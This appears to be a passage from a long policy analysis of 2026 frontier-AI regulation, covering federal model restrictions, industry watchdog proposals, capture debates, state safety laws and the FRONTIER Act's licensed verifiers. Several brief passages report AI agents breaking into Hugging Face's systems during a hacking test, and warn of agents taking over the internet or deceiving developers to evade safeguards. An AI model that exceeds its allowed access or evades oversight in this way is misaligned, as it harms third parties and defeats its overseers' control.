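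The arrangement lacks most of the protections that usually come with a licence. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work under statutes, and applicants know which office will decide and roughly what they must prove. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that even the list of models the framework covers was unclear.

### Who asked, and who gained

The government first used this power on a leading incumbent, Anthropic, which a simple account of capture through entry barriers does not predict. Anthropic had asked for something like a licensing regime. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated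 research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism, which the government's order to Anthropic did not offer.

Anthropic's newest models were unavailable for 19 days, which gave its competitors an advantage, though OpenAI then lost 12 days of its own. The shutdown did Anthropic no obvious lasting damage. By September, the media scholar Dave Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the AI race (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

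The effect on entry is harder to measure because there are no public figures on how many developers gave up or held a model back. A small developer whose models fall below the classified threshold has nothing to submit. If its models improve, it will face a test it can't read, run by officials who already know its larger rivals.

The effect on safety is also uncertain. Officials may have had classified evidence about Fable 5, but they published no finding that it was more dangerous than its competitors. A review before release also misses dangers from models still in the laboratory. In July, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of hacking skill.

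These facts do not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires the industry to have brought about the shift. Political control is a better description. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But given that history, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials acted because of the evidence or because of the dispute.

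Favouritism towards a company would be just as hard to detect. Amazon, whose researchers found the flaw, invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so it could have gained or lost by reporting the problem. Customers chosen as trusted partners could benefit a lot from getting a model first. The capture by concealment that Laffont and Tirole described is also possible, since the agencies have hidden nearly everything.

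The government's own testers have also become less independent. The Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, long known as CAISI, tests models under agreements with developers. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some observers thought this might bring the centre more money and attention, but critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

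To address secrecy, the Atlantic Council proposed that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Commerce be allowed to act only on a written finding from CAISI. Congressional committees would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Atlantic Council also warned that developers might stop volunteering information if doing so could trigger a shutdown, much as pilots had been unwilling to report incidents to the FAA.

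### An industry-funded standards body

In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different examiner, modeled on FINRA. FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

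According to SiliconANGLE, companies would supply most of the computing power and technical staff. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and several investors praised the plan. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write for the Council on Foreign Relations.

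The firms that the new body would regulate have praised the proposal, which is a reason to look closely at its design. An examiner that depends on developers for its budget, computers and engineers would find it hard to fail one of them. To address this, Hassabis proposed a board of independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, whose models anyone can download and who have the most to fear from rules written by the large companies. In the version that Bloomberg described, the SEC would also oversee the body. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate its authority to such organisations. However, the SEC has no particular experience of AI.

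The Hugging Face incident may have given AI developers the same motive to police one another that nuclear utilities have. But nuclear peer review supplements a public regulator that can close a plant, while the body Hassabis proposed would begin without any power to compel compliance. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) explains that Amodei wanted a federal agency that would have the power to block releases from the day it began work.

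### Pacing the frontier and the charge of capture

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers slow down in three steps. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
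2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law might forbid an agreement.
3. Governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, answered the next day. In a post that Townhall (2026) reprints, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" at the frontier, so they could slow down and "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law to form a cartel, and a regulatory approval process that would shield them from lawsuits over harmful products. He also objected to using the two companies' favoured evaluators to police competitors that were not at the frontier. He said they would earn goodwill if they slowed down without demanding rules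 in return, but that otherwise the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

This is a fair test of sincerity, but it leaves out the reason for coordination. Developers had signed a statement in July admitting to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Rivals catch up if only the leaders slow down, but the leaders keep their lead if a law slows everyone at the same rate. A rule's scope therefore matters more than its proposer's motives. A rule that binds only the most advanced developers burdens them, whereas one that also limits how fast others can approach the frontier protects them.

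Amodei had answered the general charge of capture in August. Fortune quotes him as trying "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". His computing-power threshold fits that description, since it exempts small developers. The exemption would protect newcomers until they become serious competitors, whereas in the pricing model used earlier for disclosure rules, an exemption protected the established firms.

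The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a stronger objection on behalf of open-source models, comparing the plan to drug companies writing approval rules that keep out generics. A developer can't recall a model it has published for download, so a power to reverse releases favors Anthropic, which runs its models on computers it controls, over open-source rivals. Anthropic has this advantage whatever Amodei intends, but open models also carry a greater danger because nobody can withdraw a harmful one.

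The independence of the evaluators is also in doubt. METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size gives Accenture a good reason not to upset Anthropic.

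In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. These steps meet part of Sacks's challenge.

Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf did not think such a company should set the pace for everyone. His objection would apply even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

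### The antitrust suit

Sacks had told the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, while denying that they needed relief from antitrust law. Five days after his post, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had made a similar agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their argument that a joint slowdown makes subscriptions worth less. They relied largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it.

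Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver to begin safety work. Public statements that progress should slow are weaker evidence of an illegal agreement than an agreed schedule would be. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that the plaintiffs accepted the need to slow down but thought a private agreement let each company avoid responsibility for its own products.

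A waiver that only let companies exchange test results would give them much less room to collude than one that let them agree on release dates. The Civil Aeronautics Board's control of fares illustrates the danger of the broader waiver.

### The case for mandatory vetting

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, argued that a proper law should replace arbitrary permission. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) observed that the government responded very differently to GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, although the two models had similar abilities. He thought an approval was worth something only if it rested on evidence and not on a developer's relationship with the White House. He proposed compulsory vetting before release, with decisions that officials could reverse and would explain as openly as security allows. He argued that the government already has a veto, in response to those who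 fear giving it one.

Sexton acknowledged weaknesses in two kinds of examiner, CAISI and independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers. CAISI could use classified information easily, but it might work as slowly as the FDA and would leave release decisions open to White House interference. Private verifiers might be quicker, but the developers would pay them, and they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, private verifiers would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who would decide whether to stop the model.

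| Arrangement | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| American practice in 2026 | Federal agencies, with a classified benchmark | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Hassabis's proposal | A standards body that developers fund | Nobody at first, since it starts as voluntary |
| Amodei's proposal | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | The government, for four specified dangers |
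| Sexton, first option | CAISI | CAISI |
| Sexton, second option | Private verifiers that developers pay | Commerce Secretary, under the FRONTIER Act |

Mandatory vetting would not remove the incentive for capture and could increase it by making the official's decision final. But a statute would give outsiders something to compare the decision with. An agency that cannot afford to run its own tests has to rely on the developers' results, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and wanted at least $100 million.

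### China's filing system

China already requires public chatbots to be reviewed. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Chinese term for the procedure means putting something on record, but in practice it works as a licence because the company can't open the service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing.

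The developer tests its own model against a published standard, and officials check the results. Under the 2024 version, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The forbidden subjects include discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". Much of the review is therefore political censorship, and a model can pass without anyone establishing that it is safe in Amodei's or Sexton's sense.

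The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Another 105 products built on models already on file had gone through a lighter local registration by the end of 2024. The first group of companies to open their services to the public, in August 2023, included the large companies Baidu and ByteDance and the start-ups Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, opened its chatbot two weeks later.

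That record counts against a simple form of entry-barrier capture, because start-ups passed at the same time as incumbents and the regulator did not limit how many could pass. American chatbots are missing from the lists, which helps Chinese developers as a group, though OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to serve mainland China. The regulator publishes only the services it accepts, so the lists do not show how many small companies failed or never applied.

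## Disclosure, incident-reporting and audit laws for frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while federal officials negotiated in private over which models could go on sale. State officials can't refuse a model under these laws, so the main risk is corrosive capture, as with the pollution inventory. Illinois also requires outside audits, and a bill in Congress would license some of the auditors, which would give officials control over who may enter the auditing business.

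### How SB 53 works

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the act applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training of the same model. Reaching that threshold would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

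All these companies, which the law calls frontier developers, have three main duties.

- When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and some basic facts such as the languages it supports.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
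- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

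A "large frontier developer" is a company whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It must summarise its risk assessments in each model report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

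The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2 percent of revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the section on fines does not cover them if they fail to do so. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation.

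### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set higher fines and barred developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". A March 2026 amendment replaced much of the bill with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

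The final version of New York's RAISE Act kept some features that California's law lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office can update the rules without new legislation, but it also gives companies a smaller and less visible group of people to lobby.

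Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimated the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Since developers sell the same models everywhere, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice.

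The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, which independent drafters delivered to the European Commission in July 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and those that don't must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

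Under that chapter, developers also write their own frameworks, but they send their model reports to the Commission's AI Office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers publish the reports. The European system is therefore closer to registration than to disclosure. European officials see more than Californian officials do, but customers and researchers may see less.

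| Rules | Main duties begin | Compulsory outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with the code | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

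### Size thresholds and small developers

As with chemical dossiers, the fixed cost of compliance weighs most on small firms. Suppose that writing a framework, testing against it and reporting the results costs $5 million a year. That is 10 percent of sales for a company with $50 million in revenue, 1 percent for one with $500 million and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. SB 53 exempts the smallest of these companies, so the burden relative to sales is heaviest for a company that has just passed $500 million.

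California exempts companies with low sales, which should help newcomers catch up, as should the computing threshold in Amodei's proposal. But a start-up that raised billions of dollars and trained an extremely capable model would not need a framework if it sold almost nothing.

Exempting small firms may not protect them if their customers care about compliance. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, provides evidence of how this can happen. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU residents. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised relative concentration by an estimated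 17 percent.

A market can become more concentrated even if the largest firms gain no customers. Suppose three suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 websites. The sum of their squared market shares, a measure of concentration, is 0.38. If the smallest supplier loses half its websites and they don't switch to another supplier, the sum rises to 0.43.

The rise in concentration came mainly from suppliers that used personal data, which fits the view that the law caused it. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study measures websites' choices, not suppliers' compliance costs, so it does not show that those costs drove small suppliers out. Websites may instead have chosen Google because they trusted it more than a start-up to comply with the law.

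A hospital choosing an AI model could likewise prefer a developer with a published framework and a clean audit. An exempt start-up would then have to produce the same documents to win the contract. But frontier training already costs so much that these documents are a minor obstacle. A think-tank economist interviewed for a study of industry influence said that regulatory barriers to entry do not apply to "billion-dollar training runs".

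### Supporters, opponents and amendments

Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025). Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it (Anthropic, 2025). Amodei had "mixed feelings" about the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, because he thought its precise tests would soon be out of date. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he praised SB 53 for distinguishing between large and small companies. Anthropic was above the size threshold, so it was supporting a rule that would bind it and spare its smaller rivals.

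Anthropic already published a framework, however, so the law required little more of it. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, described the bill as putting developers' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". A company that already keeps such promises gains if its competitors must keep them too, which gives it a motive to support the law. But the public also gains if the promises are worth keeping.

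OpenAI, which had opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed, moved further. In August 2025 it asked him to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they followed the EU code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 contains a much narrower provision, which lets a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least as strict. By September 2026 Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development, which went far beyond anything in the state laws.

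Trade associations opposed SB 53, and they won changes. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists ways in which legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns":

- They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They excluded models below the computing threshold.
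- They removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation.

The committee's explanation is unusually direct evidence that opponents caused the changes. Most of the earlier cases fail this causation part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Whether the changes harmed the public is less clear. Raising the revenue threshold spared medium-sized companies but did not help the largest ones. Dropping the audits helped the largest companies most and made false statements harder to detect.

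Illinois then restored the audits that California had dropped, with the first due two years earlier than California's would have been. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. An industry that weakens a bill in one state may therefore have to fight the same provision again in another.

Companies and their investors can also try to influence who writes the next law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

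### Three studies of industry influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and two co-authors asked how AI companies influence American policy and whether the result is regulatory capture. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of possible routes of influence and asked which mattered most.

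| Route | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as funding researchers | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts or famous executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

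Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, although that was the usual meaning of "capture" in public debate about AI. Most did not think American policy was already captured. The sample was small and the interviews predated the state laws, so they are better evidence of how influence works than of how much effect it has.

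Some interviewees' comments closely anticipated SB 53, which is built on developers' own frameworks. One expert said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies might want their existing practices made law, so that competitors would have to match them.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles. They collected 25 of the articles themselves and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. The most common mechanism was disregard for existing laws,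 at 17 percent. About half the articles also contained a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers depend heavily on definitions and on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had collected but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Two people read each article separately. Their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35, and they then agreed on a final list through discussion. Many of the mechanisms would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, has not bent a regulator to its purposes. Birhane and her colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their list is most useful as a guide to where to look for it.

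By contrast, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material through public comments alone. It examined the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study did not test whether comments changed any rule. It also could not cover private meetings, which some of the experts in the earlier interviews had mentioned.

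### What the public has learned from the reports

In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Its plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Developers can include the report required for each model in a longer document, such as the "system cards" that several companies already published. Much of the published material is therefore what the leading companies were already producing. The law mainly requires them to keep publishing it and allows fines for false statements in it.

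The public has learned nothing from the incident reports so far, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymous summary until January 2027. Secrecy has a real justification, since a report might describe a weakness that attackers could use, but it also resembles the FDA's handling of the stapler reports, which surgeons could not see. Anonymity will be harder to provide than it is for NASA, which receives far more reports. If only a few developers report a few incidents, officials may have to remove nearly all the detail to hide which company was involved.

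The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Other events count if they cause harm on the catastrophic scale, or if the model deceives its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An event like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, with no injuries and less than $1 billion of damage, would be reportable only if it involved such deception. The law often leaves developers to decide whether to disclose these events.

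### Developers that write their own standard

SB 53 lists the subjects a large developer's framework must cover but sets no limit on risk. The developer sets its own limit, and the state can fine it for breaking its framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer pledges not to release any model that passes a certain test of skill with biological weapons, and another pledges to "consider" the results. If both release a model that passes, only the first has broken the law.

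Publication partly limits this problem. Customers, employees and journalists can compare the two frameworks, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. As with the pollution inventory, publication works best when readers can penalize a developer for a weak promise, but few customers can judge whether a threshold for dangerous biological capabilities is too high.

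Illinois's audit, which checks whether a developer complied with the law and followed its own framework, could detect a false report or a skipped test. But a developer that made vaguer promises in its framework would still pass. Preventing that requires someone other than the developer to judge whether the framework is good enough, and whoever does so has far more power over the company than an auditor who only checks compliance.

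### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July 2026, would create that power at the federal level. It sorts developers into tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
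| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

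The tiers depend partly on spending, so they would cover many well-funded start-ups that SB 53 misses. The bill also counts theft of model weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is hurt. A large developer could not build or run a frontier model without a current filing, but the filing covers ownership and contact details, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

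Under the bill, as in Illinois, an annual audit would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. For a very large developer, an independent verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months, and within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk.

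If the Commerce Secretary then suspended the model, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this process would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. It would give developers more protection than Anthropic had when the government shut off its models in June 2026.

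Two provisions favour developers in other ways. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them, so dangerous models could fall outside the law if better methods let companies train them with less computing power. The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Developers would gain a single set of rules, and opponents of a provision would need to defeat it only once. State attorneys general could still choose to receive reports and enforce the federal law.

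### Licensing the auditors

The bill would require verifiers to hold a licence from a new under secretary of commerce. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and have an adequate testing plan. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if a verifier lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected. Developers could release models without a licence, so officials would control entry to the market for verification instead of the market for AI.

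*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments license private regulators to compete for AI companies' business. Hadfield and Clark acknowledged the danger that these regulators would help their clients cheat on the government's goals, but argued that officials could watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. That advantage mostly disappears at the frontier, where there are few very large developers.

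Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary scheme in which developers that obtained a certificate from an authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, similarly let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Because such a certificate is valuable, developers will prefer the body that grants it most easily unless officials punish lax bodies.

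The FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to undergo verification, but they would still choose and hire their own verifiers. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from each client, and one client wants a weakness left out of its report. If the verifier includes the weakness, it has a 30 percent chance of losing the client, for an expected loss of $6 million. If it omits the weakness, officials may find out and revoke its licence. With one client, it would then lose $20 million, so omitting the weakness has the lower expected cost unless the chance of discovery is above 30 percent. With three clients, it would lose $60 million, and that threshold falls to 10 percent.

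Having only a few verifiers could make each of them more honest, because each would have a more valuable licence to protect. It would also let them charge more and give them a reason to lobby for licensing standards that keep out new verifiers. This is the entry-barrier capture that Stigler described, with auditors as the incumbents. Having more verifiers would lower fees but could leave each one dependent on a single developer.

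The bill includes some defences against capture. A developer may not tie its compliance auditor's pay to the audit's result, and neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the under secretary. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of verifiers, barriers to entry and the verifiers' independence from the industry. Some of the bill's support has come from groups with ties to Ball. Fathom, where he was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, welcomed the bill as a step towards a competitive market. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball was also a fellow, praised the bill's flexibility because it does not fix technical standards in law.

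Other provisions would weaken the pressure on verifiers to be rigorous. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a verifier. But it also gives verifiers less reason to resist their clients, and leaves officials to do more of the policing. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary, so a White House that wanted to help or punish a developer could also try to influence who holds a licence.

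California's AB 1405, another 2025 bill, would regulate auditors more lightly. They would enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and the agency would publish a list of them and accept reports of misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to find and compare but give officials little power to choose among them, so it would do little to keep out competitors or auditors that pass every company they audit.
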